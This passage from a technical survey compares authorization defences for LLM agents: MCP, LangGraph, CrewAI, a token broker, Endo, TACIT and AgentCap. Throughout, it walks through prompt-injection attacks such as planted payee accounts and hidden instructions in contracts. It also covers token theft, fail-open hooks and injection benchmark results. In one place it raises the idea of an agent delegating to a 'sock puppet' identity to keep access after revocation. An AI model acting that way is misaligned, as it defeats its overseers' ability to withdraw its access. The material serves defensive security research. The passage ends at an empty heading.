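| R1, provenance | Every grant traces back to a human's grant. | partial | partial |
| R2, attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow access. | no | no |
| R3, sender constraint | A token works only for the agent that received it. | partial | partial |
| R4, short lifetime | Tokens expire quickly. | yes | yes |
| R5, rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically. | partial | no |
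| R6, revocation | Enforcement points learn promptly of revoked access. | partial | no |
| R7, audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain. | no | partial |
| R8, outside enforcement | Infrastructure makes the decision, not the model. | partial | partial |

The two ratings differ on R5, R6 and R7 without explanation. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the standards comparison as their own reading and invite others to question it.

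The evidence is strongest for LangGraph because the researchers ran it. They replaced the model with a script that made forbidden calls, and LangGraph carried them out. For CrewAI and AutoGen, two other frameworks for teams of agents, the researchers read the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. They concluded that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight requirements by default and leave all four threats open.

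This agrees with what Mellafe Zuvic found for LangGraph using different methods. But none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. A framework that runs every call does less harm if the receiving component checks requests itself. For instance, a document store that verifies attenuated tokens would refuse a forbidden request whichever framework sent it. The payout example is worse because the only credential the payment service receives is the shop's valid key.

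### Authorization in MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, authorization is optional and applies to HTTP connections. Local programs that communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead.

Where a server does use it, the agent's client gets an OAuth token and sends it with every request. The server must check that the token was issued for that server, so the worker can't use a token for the document store at the payroll server. Within the document store, the token's scopes, such as `files:read`, limit what the worker can do. The server can consider a request's arguments when deciding which scopes the request needs, but the specification doesn't require a rule for each file or recipient.

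Scopes can also grow during a session. When a request needs more access, the server lists the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token that adds them to the ones it requested before. This is convenient for the user, who keeps earlier permissions, but it's the reverse of attenuation. MCP has no built-in way for an orchestrator to derive a narrower token for its worker.

Two of Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings for MCP look too high. They give it partial credit for R3 because a token works at only one server. But these are bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen one at that server, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the requests will look legitimate. The full credit for R4 is also doubtful, because the same document recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them.

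MCP also forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices*, forwarded tokens can make requests appear in the other service's logs under the wrong identity. The server must use its own token instead. The log then correctly names the immediate caller, but the worker's name is lost unless the new token or some other record includes it.

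The MCP documents use "confused deputy" mainly for a narrower attack on servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared client identity. A user approves access once, and their browser keeps a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a new client and sends the user a link. The outside service recognises the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker gets access in the user's name. MCP prevents this by requiring the server to ask for consent separately for each client. That doesn't help when an injected instruction causes an approved client to misuse its own token.

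Many servers have more basic problems with authentication. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote MCP servers. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

### An authorization broker

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues tokens and checks every tool call. When the orchestrator delegates to the worker, it asks the broker for a new token with less access and a short lifetime. The broker binds this token to the worker's workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program. They model it on SPIFFE, an existing standard for such identities. When the worker calls a tool, the broker does roughly this:

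```
def authorize(token, caller, action):
    require valid_signature(token)
    require not revoked(token)              # or any token it came from
    require caller == token.identity        # the caller's workload identity
    require action satisfies every limit in token
    log(token.chain, action)
    permit
```

The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a limit from a token or delegating someone else's token. It also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, although any correct signature check should do this. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker on another machine would add a network trip to every call. The orchestrator also has to contact the broker for every delegation, as with OAuth token exchange.

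A test of how much damage a compromised worker could do used 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. With an ordinary bearer token, the worker could take all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average.

Both numbers follow largely from the setup. The bearer token covered everything, while the broker's tokens covered only the worker's task, which averaged 1.5 actions. A company that issued its worker a separate bearer token for one file would also get a small number. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the gap depends on the environment, but emphasise that the worker's reach doesn't grow as the company adds tools. That is an advantage, but it comes from narrow delegation, which the orchestrator or a developer still has to specify.

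They tested the broker with simulated actions, without a live model or any of the four frameworks. They also haven't released its code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. ScopeGate's code is public, with a script that reruns the payout demonstration and the static attacks.

### Stolen identities and harmful calls within scope

One attack on the broker succeeded, but it required both the worker's token and its workload identity. If a thief only copies the token from a log, the broker refuses it because the thief's workload identity doesn't match the one in the token. If the thief can also present the worker's identity, perhaps by stealing its private key or taking over the machine it runs on, the broker can't tell the thief from the worker and logs the thief's requests under the worker's name.

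Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design. Binding tokens to identities therefore protects against leaked tokens but not against a compromised machine. It may also do little to separate agents that run inside one program, as the steps of a LangGraph graph can, because they would probably share a workload identity.

Their claim that the broker blocks all four threats is harder to accept. They define the confused deputy in T1 as an agent that uses its authority in a way nobody intended, but the broker checks only whether the agent has authority. It refuses calls outside the token's limits but, as with attenuated tokens, it permits the leak if the orchestrator is allowed to share the contract with anyone and obeys the hidden line.

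The confused deputy that the broker blocked in the test must therefore have tried something outside its token's limits, which makes it hard to distinguish from privilege escalation. The broker meets the stated standard that a hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing that authority.

ScopeGate can be stricter because it checks values that a broad token might not restrict, such as the recipient's address, but it has the same limit. If an email leads the support agent to refund a genuine customer who isn't owed anything, the call passes all five checks as long as the amount is below the ceiling.

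Dantuluri and Sundi suggest combining a broker with a policy engine that evaluates individual calls. The broker would identify whose authority the worker is using, and the engine would check whether that use is acceptable. Neither can determine whether the customer deserved the refund without the sales records and a rule for interpreting them.

### Changes since the audits

LangChain's developers have added more ways to check calls, but developers who use the framework still have to turn them on. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a component that pauses calls to chosen tools until a person approves or rejects them. A developer can add a test of the arguments so that, for example, only payouts to unfamiliar accounts pause. This test runs again after the person answers. If the account now counts as familiar, perhaps because someone has added it to a list of known accounts, the tool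 runs even if the person rejected the call.

LangChain 1.5, which followed version 1.4 of 1 September (*Changelog*, 2026), includes a beta feature called Auto mode. According to LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware*, it uses a model to block risky tool calls. The model may catch some harmful calls that a fixed rule would allow, but an attacker might be able to fool it too, so Auto mode isn't the deterministic check that Mellafe Zuvic asked for. A developer who wants a deterministic check can put it in LangChain's wrapper around tool execution, which receives each call and decides whether to run it.

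CrewAI also lets developers run their own code, called a hook, before each tool call. CrewAI's *Execution hooks* explains that a hook can stop the call by raising an error named `HookAborted`. Without a hook there is no check. If a hook fails with any other error, CrewAI ignores the error and runs the tool, so a bug in the policy code can let a forbidden call through. A careful developer would turn every failure into a refusal:

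```
def before_tool_call(ctx):
    try:
        allowed = policy_allows(ctx)
    except Exception:
        allowed = False
    if not allowed:
        raise HookAborted("denied by policy")
```

Microsoft has stopped adding features to AutoGen and is directing customers to its new Agent Framework, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The guide *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* explains that the new framework can require a person's approval for a tool, but the default is `never_require`. A developer who exposes a payout tool and keeps that default would let the model choose the account without a person's approval.

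## Agents in object-capability languages: Endo Familiar and TACIT

LangGraph and similar frameworks run a tool call with whatever credential the developer gave the tool. The agent can instead write programs in a language where code can use only the objects someone has given it. The agent needs no key or account for the document store, and if nobody has given it the payroll folder, it cannot even express a request for that folder. Two projects from 2026 work this way. Endo Familiar uses a restricted form of JavaScript that limits what code can reach while it runs. TACIT uses Scala, whose compiler works out before the code runs what it could use.

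### Running an agent's code in Endo

Endo is an open-source framework for running JavaScript that isn't fully trusted, such as plugins. In ordinary JavaScript, any code can call global functions such as `fetch`, which contacts the network, and can change built-in objects that the rest of the program relies on. Endo uses Hardened JavaScript, which adds three tools. `lockdown` makes the built-in objects safe to share, `harden` freezes an object so that code that receives it can't change its methods, and a `Compartment` runs code with only the globals and modules its creator supplies. Code in a compartment can get a capability only as an argument, a return value, a global or a module.

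The Familiar is a user interface for Endo, with Kris Kowal as its technical lead. Miller described it as still in progress in a March discussion (Karp, *Comparing capability systems*, 2026). The daemon behind it is a background program that hosts other programs in separate processes. According to Endo's page for the daemon, a guest program makes requests through a public interface and the user answers them through a private one.

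*Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, a plan Kowal posted on GitHub as kriskowal, describes an AI agent that starts with few capabilities. It can store names, exchange messages with the user, and request more capabilities. It must request even the network address and credential of its own language model. When the model writes code, the agent shows the user a request to run it.

In the Familiar demonstration, the agent starts with one document it can read. It then receives a mount of one directory, which is an object for working with the files in that directory. The agent writes a program that takes the mount and produces a read-only version. After a review, the program runs with no authority apart from the mount. Here is a sketch of such a program, with invented method names and without the asynchronous calls that Endo would use:

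```
const readOnly = dir => harden({
  list: ()     => dir.list(),
  read: (name) => dir.read(name),
  open: (name) => readOnly(dir.open(name))    // wrap subfolders as well
});

readOnly(mount)
```

The new object has no method for writing. The `open` line needs the most careful review. If it returned `dir.open(name)` directly, anyone holding the read-only directory could open a subfolder and write to it, which is the kind of leak that membranes prevent.

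Running the program with no authority beyond the mount makes the review easier. If the agent has obeyed a hidden instruction and added a line that sends the files to an outside address, that line fails because the program has no network access. The reviewer still has to look for damage that the mount allows. The program could delete files, or return an object that quietly writes to the directory when someone asks for a particular file name.

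The read-only version also doesn't restrict an agent that keeps the original mount. It restricts a worker that receives the read-only version instead.

File names can cause trouble even with a correct wrapper, because `read` takes a string. If the directory passes that string to an ordinary file system, a name such as `../payroll.xlsx` may lead outside the directory. In *String processing errors*, Karp (2026) looks for a way to grant access to everything in a folder, including files added later, without relying on code that cleans up strings. He proposes that the owner keep a map from names to capabilities and look up each requested name there. A name that leads outside the folder would have no entry. Shapiro had cautioned earlier in the discussion that someone can change what a name refers to while a program is looking it up, even in a capability system.

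### Petnames

People can't read object references, so Endo lets them use petnames, which are names that a user chooses for their own capabilities. The user might call a directory "deals" while the agent calls it "source files". To grant access, the user picks "deals" from a list of things they have already named, so they can tell what they are granting without interpreting a key or a long path.

Kowal explained in the April discussion of string errors that AI agents in the Familiar also have to use petnames. An agent sees the names that senders propose, but it chooses its own. The designers don't want it to see locators, which are URL-like strings that designate capabilities. The agent can't turn a locator into a capability, but a hidden instruction could cause it to send the string to someone who can.

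A leaked petname is harmless by comparison, because "source files" refers to the directory only in that agent's own list. Miller compares petnames to positions in a c-list, the numbered list of capabilities that some operating systems keep for each program. Petnames partly address the concern of Bucci and colleagues that language models can't keep secrets, since the text the model reads contains no secret that would give access to the directory.

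A petname doesn't guarantee anything about the object behind it. If the agent proposes the name "deals, read-only", the user still depends on the review of the wrapper's code.

People can also misjudge how much they are sharing. Karp recalls an editor designed by Marc Stiegler with separate tabs for editing, reading and appending. Its Share button granted whatever the current tab allowed, so people editing a document sometimes shared write access by mistake. The designers added a small menu to the Share button, which meant an extra click for every grant, something Karp calls "not terrible, but annoying nevertheless".

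### Full and selective revocation

In a Hacker News discussion that zmanian started in April 2026, Kowal said that once you give a capability to anyone, including a bot, you can't stop that capability from spreading. He advised designers to build in revocation from the start and to assume that all the bots in a network share everything they receive.

A code change that Kowal proposed in February 2026, *feat(daemon): Reaper*, connects revocation to petnames. The daemon stores a formula for each object, which records how to construct it and which other objects it needs. If the user deletes every petname that keeps an object in use, directly or through other objects, the daemon must revoke it. Suppose the user has two names:

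```
"deals"             ->  mount
"deals, read-only"  ->  read-only version  ->  mount
```

Deleting "deals" doesn't revoke the mount, because the read-only version still depends on it. If the user deletes both names and nothing else keeps the mount in use, the daemon revokes both objects. It also shuts down any process and disconnects any remote party that still holds a reference to them.

Shutting down a whole process to remove one reference is drastic. Kowal's reason is that developers then only have to handle a restart, instead of writing elaborate code to handle single references that suddenly stop working. The change was still waiting for approval in late March.

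Miller prefers selective revocation. In the February discussion that Karp started, he expected the Familiar to soon get Kowal's full revocation, which cuts off everyone downstream, and to get selective revocation "much later".

Kowal expected full and selective revocation soon and described an interface that could support both. Deleting a single petname might not revoke anything, as with "deals", so the user could open a list of all the local petname paths that lead to the same capability. Pressing "delete all" would revoke it fully, and deleting only some paths would revoke it selectively. For example, the user might delete the path through the agent's saved names and keep their own.

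Karp argues in the same discussion that revoking someone's access should also end the grants they made. Otherwise, an agent that expects to lose its access can delegate to a "sock puppet", another identity it controls, and keep its access that way. Rob Meijer described a system he once worked on that took a different approach. If Alan revoked Rob's access, Alan would get a list of the grants Rob had made and could decide which to keep.

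Karp replied that Alan rarely knows whom Rob delegated to, so Alan can do little except revoke them all. Horton's store can avoid this problem because every introduction passes through it. Kowal's list would cover only local paths, so if the agent had shared the directory with agents on another company's machine, the user probably couldn't choose which of them to revoke.

A revocation also has to reach the object. Matt Rice, another participant, pointed out that revocation fails if the delegator's network connection is down, and suggested grants that expire unless the delegator keeps renewing them. Karp accepted this as a backup, but noted that a delegator may want to end access before the grant expires.

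### Capture checking in TACIT

In Endo, somebody has to read the agent's code to know what it might do with the mount. TACIT automates part of that review. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a server that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. Instead of making separate tool calls, the agent sends the server Scala code, which has to use TACIT's library for files, commands and network connections. The server runs the code only if it passes the compiler's checks.

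In most languages, the type of a function describes its input and its output. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds the capabilities that the function may use:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | takes text, returns a number and uses no capabilities |
| `String ->{outFile} Unit` | takes text, returns nothing useful and may use `outFile` |
| `String => Unit` | takes text, returns nothing useful and may use any capability |

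The compiler usually infers the list in braces, called the capture set. The set includes everything the function might use, so a function that writes to `outFile` only in some cases still has `outFile` in its type. A function with a smaller capture set can replace one with a larger set, but not the other way round. A function with an empty set is pure, which here means that it can compute a result but can't write a file, send a message or have any other side effect.

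TACIT uses this to protect confidential data. Its library puts the contents of protected files in a container called `Classified`. Code can work on the contents through the container's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions. Suppose an agent submits this:

```
val contract: Classified[String] =
  readClassified("secret/contract.txt")

contract.map(text => text.length)            // accepted
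contract.map(text => outFile.write(text))    // rejected
```

The first function only counts characters. Its type is `String -> Int`, so `map` accepts it, and the count comes back in another `Classified` container. The second function uses `outFile`, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{outFile} Unit`, where `{outFile}` is the capture set. But `map` requires `String -> Unit`, whose capture set is empty, so the compiler rejects the code and nothing runs, including the harmless first call.

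Agents in the experiments wrote code much like the second call. In one case, the compiler reported that the capability `outFile` "cannot flow into capture set {}".

The agent also can't get around this by opening the output file inside the function, because opening files requires an input/output capability, which would appear in the capture set. Nor can it use type casts or reflection to hide a capability, because TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that bans both. Scala can't rule out exceptions, which might carry confidential text out of the function, so TACIT catches them while the code runs.

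Capture checking also limits how long access lasts. An agent that needs ordinary files asks for a directory and supplies a block of code to run with it. The compiler rejects any block whose result still contains a file reference, so the access ends when the block does. This needs no caretaker, but it gives the user no way to end access before the block finishes.

TACIT checks file paths only at runtime, when the library rejects any path outside the directory. The compiler can't prevent the string problem that Karp described, so the library has to handle names such as `../payroll.xlsx` correctly.

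### A summary the agent can't read

In an example close to the contract case, Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that compares confidential contracts and summarises the changes. The agent has read access to a document database and write access to one output file. It also has a text-comparison tool and a second language model, which has no tools and no memory of earlier requests.

The agent writes a program that passes the contracts to the second model, which the company trusts and runs locally. The resulting summary is also `Classified`. If the program prints the summary, the user's terminal shows it, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

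A hidden instruction in the contract therefore never reaches the agent. The local model reads it but can't send an email. It might still follow the instruction in other ways, such as by leaving an unfavourable clause out of the summary. The types don't guarantee that the local model discards the contract between requests, so whoever runs the model has to ensure that it does.

The protection can also block legitimate work. If the user wants to send the contract to a lawyer, the agent can't read the text and paste it into an email. Someone with permission to open the container would have to send it, or the library would need a function for this.

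Under TACIT, an agent could still leak information through timing, by making a computation take longer when a confidential document contains a certain word. Scala's checks do not apply to outside commands that the company allows the agent to run, so Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well. The basic capture-checking system has machine-checked proofs, but there is not yet a proof that safe mode provides its promised guarantees.

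### Tests of blocked leaks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 prompt injections each, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials had a malicious user, who either asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have a good reason. An attack succeeded if any secret appeared in the agent's output. They ran every trial twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as plain text:

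| Model | Secrets | Successful injections | Successful malicious requests | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | classified | 0 of 120 | 0 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 0 of 120 | 2 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | classified | 0 of 120 | 0 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 3 of 120 | 8 of 11 | 88.3% |

The malicious requests provide the clearest evidence of TACIT's effect, especially for MiniMax. Claude resisted all the injections without TACIT, so those tests reveal little about how much TACIT helps it. Claude completed fewer tasks with plain text, possibly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time.

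They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, office work, Slack and travel. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of 963 attacks got the agent to achieve the attacker's goal, and with o4-mini-high, one did. In that case, the user wanted to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared.

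CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where data came from while a program runs, had almost the same security record. The two systems differed more in how many user tasks they completed:

| Model and defence | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
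| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

With TACIT, o4-mini-high completed 29 percentage points fewer office tasks and 21 points fewer Slack tasks than with CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' results as comparable, which is hard to accept for this model.

The AgentDojo version of TACIT may also have relied less on pure functions. The printed types of its payment and email functions list no capabilities, and its instructions warn the model that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. This suggests that a function could read a confidential bill and pay it, as some banking tasks require. If so, TACIT blocked the attacks mainly by keeping untrusted text away from the agent.

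### Effects on ordinary work

Scala with capture checking is rare in the data that models learn from, so agents might have performed worse when they had to write it. Odersky and colleagues compared it with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems:

| Model | Interface | Airline | Shop | SWE-bench Lite |
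|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | tool calls | 43.8% | 53.3% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | TACIT | 45.2% | 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | tool calls | 58.4% | 75.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | TACIT | 61.0% | 77.5% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | tool calls | 57.8% | 74.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | TACIT | 58.6% | 75.5% | not tested |

The customer-service scores, averaged over ten runs per task, rose slightly with TACIT. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed retrying, usually only once. The common mistakes they describe were ordinary Scala errors, such as forgetting that a dollar sign has a special meaning in some strings.

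The airline and shop functions, as printed, have no capabilities in their types, so the customer-service results mostly show that models can write typed Scala. They are weaker evidence of whether models can work within capability limits. SWE-bench Lite tests this better because the agent needed capabilities to access files and run commands. MiniMax solved 125 of the 300 problems with TACIT and 130 with ordinary tools, a small difference, but the comparison covers only one model.

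### Reach at runtime and flow before it

In Endo, as with object capabilities generally, an agent that holds both the contract and the user's mail can send the contract to an outside address. The user can prevent this by withholding one of them or by spotting the problem when reviewing the agent's code. In TACIT, an agent that holds both capabilities can't send the contract, as long as the contract is `Classified` and the types of mail functions include their capability. If nobody marked the contract as confidential, TACIT would allow the email too.

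Endo handles code from outside sources better than TACIT does. It can run an unchecked program because the program can access only what it receives, whereas TACIT's guarantees depend on compiling the agent's code in safe mode. Endo can also extend references over a network, using encrypted connections and random numbers too large to guess. Scala's compiler can't check code that another company runs on its own machines.

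### Who delegated the access

Neither system's developers describe it as keeping a record like Horton's. Endo's project page covers references, confinement and petnames, but doesn't mention a log of who introduced whom. Kowal's proposed change would track which connections hold which objects. That would help the daemon find an agent with access to the directory, but wouldn't show who gave the agent that access. Miller mentioned Horton only as a model for the selective revocation he hoped to have later, so Horton-style attribution in the Familiar is at most an intention.

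Even if the developers added it, the records would not provide non-repudiation on their own. Endo is adopting OCapN, a protocol for sending messages to objects on other machines. Miller explains that in protocols of this kind, the two sides authenticate each message with a shared secret key. An outsider therefore couldn't tell which side wrote a given message.

TACIT's types name capabilities but not principals. If an orchestrator gives a worker access to `outFile`, the worker's function might have the type `String ->{outFile} Unit`. This type shows that the function may write to the file, but it would be the same if the user had granted the access directly. Odersky and colleagues say that an agent could give a sub-agent some of its capabilities, and that the compiler would reject any code that went beyond them. They haven't tested this with multiple agents, and they leave audit logs to future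 work.

Terse Systems documents a Scala version of Horton, which shows that Scala programs can record delegation if developers add proxies and stubs. In principle, TACIT could give agents such proxies instead of direct references. The compiler would then limit what the worker's code could use, and the proxies and stubs would record the worker's requests and who had introduced it.

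## AgentCap: a wrapper and gateway around an agent's tools

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) works with the tool calls that agents already make, whereas Endo and TACIT require agents to write programs in a particular language. AgentCap puts a wrapper around the agent's MCP tools and a gateway in front of the tools themselves. The wrapper sends each proposed call to a policy engine. If the policy allows the call, the engine issues a short-lived token, which the gateway checks before the tool runs. The system also logs delegations.

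### One payment

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an €84 electricity bill to account 1122. The agent looks up the balance and then proposes this call:

```
tool:       send_money
recipient:  1122
amount:     84
intent:     pay_bill
```

The model picks the intent from a short list in the tool's description. The policy engine then checks seven conditions in order. The second column applies the sample banking policy from the paper:

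| Condition | In this case |
|---|---|
| The agent isn't sandboxed. | It hasn't lost its access for earlier anomalies. |
| The tool is in the policy's catalogue. | `send_money` counts as a write to the account's transfers. |
| Protected arguments come from an acceptable source. | Account 1122 appears in the user's request. |
| The policy permits the intent. | It permits `pay_bill` and `send_payment`. |
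| The agent's trust score is high enough. | It needs 0.8, which is also the default starting score. |
| The agent holds a token for each prerequisite. | It has one for `get_balance` from the same session. |
| The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination. | It holds nothing that the policy excludes alongside payments. |

Some of these conditions provide limited protection. A hijacked agent can declare `pay_bill` as easily as an uncompromised one, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the declared intent only to tie the token to one approved purpose, not as proof of good behaviour. Holding a token for `get_balance` doesn't show that the balance covers the bill. The last condition concerns tokens the agent holds at the same time. Unless the engine also counts expired tokens, an agent could read a confidential file, wait for that token to expire, and then request one to send email while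 the file's text is still in the model's context.

If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. The sample policy makes it valid for 30 seconds and one call. The gateway then does roughly this:

```
def gateway(token, caller, call):
    require signed_by(token, policy_engine)
    require now < token.expires and not revoked(token)
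    require calls_left(token) > 0
    require caller == token.agent
    require call.action == token.action
    require call.resource == token.resource
    use_one_call(token)
    return run_tool(call)
```

The token doesn't include the recipient or the amount, so the gateway can't use it to check that the call contains the values the engine approved. The wrapper has to send the same call it asked about, and AgentCap's threat model assumes that it does. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a system, IntentFlow, that guards against changes between approval and execution. It hashes the approved call, including its arguments, and checks the hash again just before the tool runs.

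### Where the recipient came from

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the user's transaction history to pay account 9999. The agent obeys and again declares `pay_bill`, but the third condition stops the payment.

The policy's author marks the user's request and certain fields that the bank controls as trusted, and free-text fields as untrusted. The author also lists `recipient` as a protected argument. During the session, AgentCap records the sources of each value. It rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted sources. Account 1122 would pass even if the planted line mentioned it, because it also appears in the user's request.

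This is called argument provenance. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the check has to consider each argument separately. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page has to influence the body of the email but shouldn't influence the recipient. A rule for the whole call can only allow both or block both.

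Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, can assign these labels automatically. On 20 real tools, it correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and a value's source 77.4% of the time. AgentCap has people write the labels instead, which avoids these errors but takes more work and allows human error.

For some tasks, no trust label works well. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used in the TACIT tests, includes a request to pay a bill saved as a text file. If the account number appears only in that file, labeling the file as untrusted blocks the payment, but labeling it as trusted lets anyone who can edit it redirect the money. The agent would need a list of approved payees or would have to ask the user.

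A value from a trusted source can also be wrong. In Ameur and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to send a report to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Of 50 such attacks, a check based only on provenance blocked none, while IntentFlow blocked all of them by comparing each value with what the user had asked for. This result is close to a best case, because the researchers gave IntentFlow a correct description of the user's intent. AgentCap's intents are broad labels such as `pay_bill`, which don't specify the payee.

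An attacker might also alter the trusted source. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) quotes the designers of AuthGraph, another provenance system, acknowledging that their check passes in this case because the value does come from the expected tool.

### The trust score

Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1. An anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to 1. Denied requests count as anomalies, as do completed calls that the host application labels anomalous. With the default settings, three anomalies in a row have this effect:

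| Anomalies | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | |
| 1 | 0.560 | |
| 2 | 0.392 | The agent loses write access. |
| 3 | 0.274 | The agent loses all access and is sandboxed. |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. The agent ended up in the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial went through.

The sample payment policy is stricter than the table suggests. It requires a score of 0.8, so an agent that starts at 0.8 can't get a new payment token after a single anomaly, which lowers its score to 0.56. It would then need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. A denial for any reason lowers the score, so an agent that tried to pay before looking up the balance would be in the same position. An attacker could also stop the user's work by planting three instructions that lead the agent to make forbidden requests, because AgentCap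 would block all three but also shut down the agent.

### From supervisor to worker

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call the orchestrator a supervisor. Suppose it has a token to read the folder that contains the contract from the earlier example. It delegates to a worker, which delegates to a checker. With made-up numbers, the chain could look like this:

| | Supervisor's token | Worker's token | Checker's token |
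|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | the policy engine | the supervisor | the worker |
| Action | read | read | read |
| Resource | deals folder | deals folder | deals folder |
| Calls allowed | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Expires | 10:02:00 | 10:01:00 | 10:00:40 |
| Remaining depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A delegated token must keep the same action and resource. It can't allow more calls or expire later than the token it came from, and its remaining depth must fall at every step. The checker has a depth of 0, so it can't delegate further. The policy also needs a rule that permits delegation between each pair of agent types, and the whole chain must belong to one session. An agent in another session can't use any of these tokens, even if it can exchange messages with the worker.

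When the checker asks for a file, the gateway verifies the chain from the last token, the leaf, back to the first one, the root:

1. It checks the worker's signature on the checker's token. It then compares that token with a copy of the worker's limits, saved at the time of delegation. The action and resource match, 2 calls is within 5, 10:00:40 is before 10:01:00, and 0 is less than 1.
2. It does the same for the worker's token and the supervisor's limits. Here 5 calls is within 20, 10:01:00 is before 10:02:00, and 1 is less than 2.
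3. It checks the policy engine's signature on the supervisor's token.

It also checks for revocations anew at every step, so revoking the supervisor's token cuts off the worker and the checker at once. The company can't remove the supervisor and still let the worker finish, which Horton allows.

The fixed resource is a serious restriction because the worker needs only the contract, but the supervisor can't narrow "deals folder" to one file. A worker that obeys a hidden instruction could use its five calls to read five other documents. A supervisor with write access also can't use the same token to delegate read access. An attenuated token like those Niyikiza proposes can limit the worker to the contract, and the orchestrator can derive it without contacting the issuer.

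In AgentCap, the policy's author would have to write a separate grant for the contract in advance, and the supervisor would have to request it. This is manageable for a few fixed resources but impractical if each task involves different files. In return, the gateway only has to check that two names are equal, whereas Niyikiza's draft needs rules for comparing nine types of constraint.

Call limits may also add up across workers, as per-name limits do in Horton. The supervisor could give 20 calls to each of five workers unless the gateway deducts the workers' calls from the supervisor's own 20.

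### Audit records

AgentCap records a decision in the same branch of code that makes it. If the logging were elsewhere, a missing call could leave the decision unrecorded. Before signing a token, AgentCap adds the record's identifier to it, so every token the engine issues points to the decision behind it. AgentCap also records denials, with the exact reason for each.

Delegations and revocations go into the same log, so the company can trace the checker's access back through the worker to the supervisor. The token has fields for the agent and the session but not for the user, so the company also has to record which user each session belongs to.

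A record can still disappear if the database crashes before saving it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a different system, which saves each decision to a chain of hashes before answering the agent. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of failure, every answer that reached an agent had a record. When Shaw let the database confirm records before they were safely on disk, seven decisions disappeared in crashes. The chains still passed verification, because a chain missing its newest entries is a shorter valid chain.

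Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report a test of this kind. Their tokens would help to reveal such a loss, since a token without a matching record shows that the record is missing, but only if somebody keeps the tokens. Saving every record first also limits throughput. On a laptop, Shaw's system managed a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while keeping delays acceptable.

These logs record decisions, which may differ from what happened. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them. An auditor would need the bank's records to find out whether AgentCap's payment went through. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's log with a complete log that another party keeps, and checking each for entries missing from the other. In its example, the agent's log lists three emails and the mail gateway's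 lists four.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

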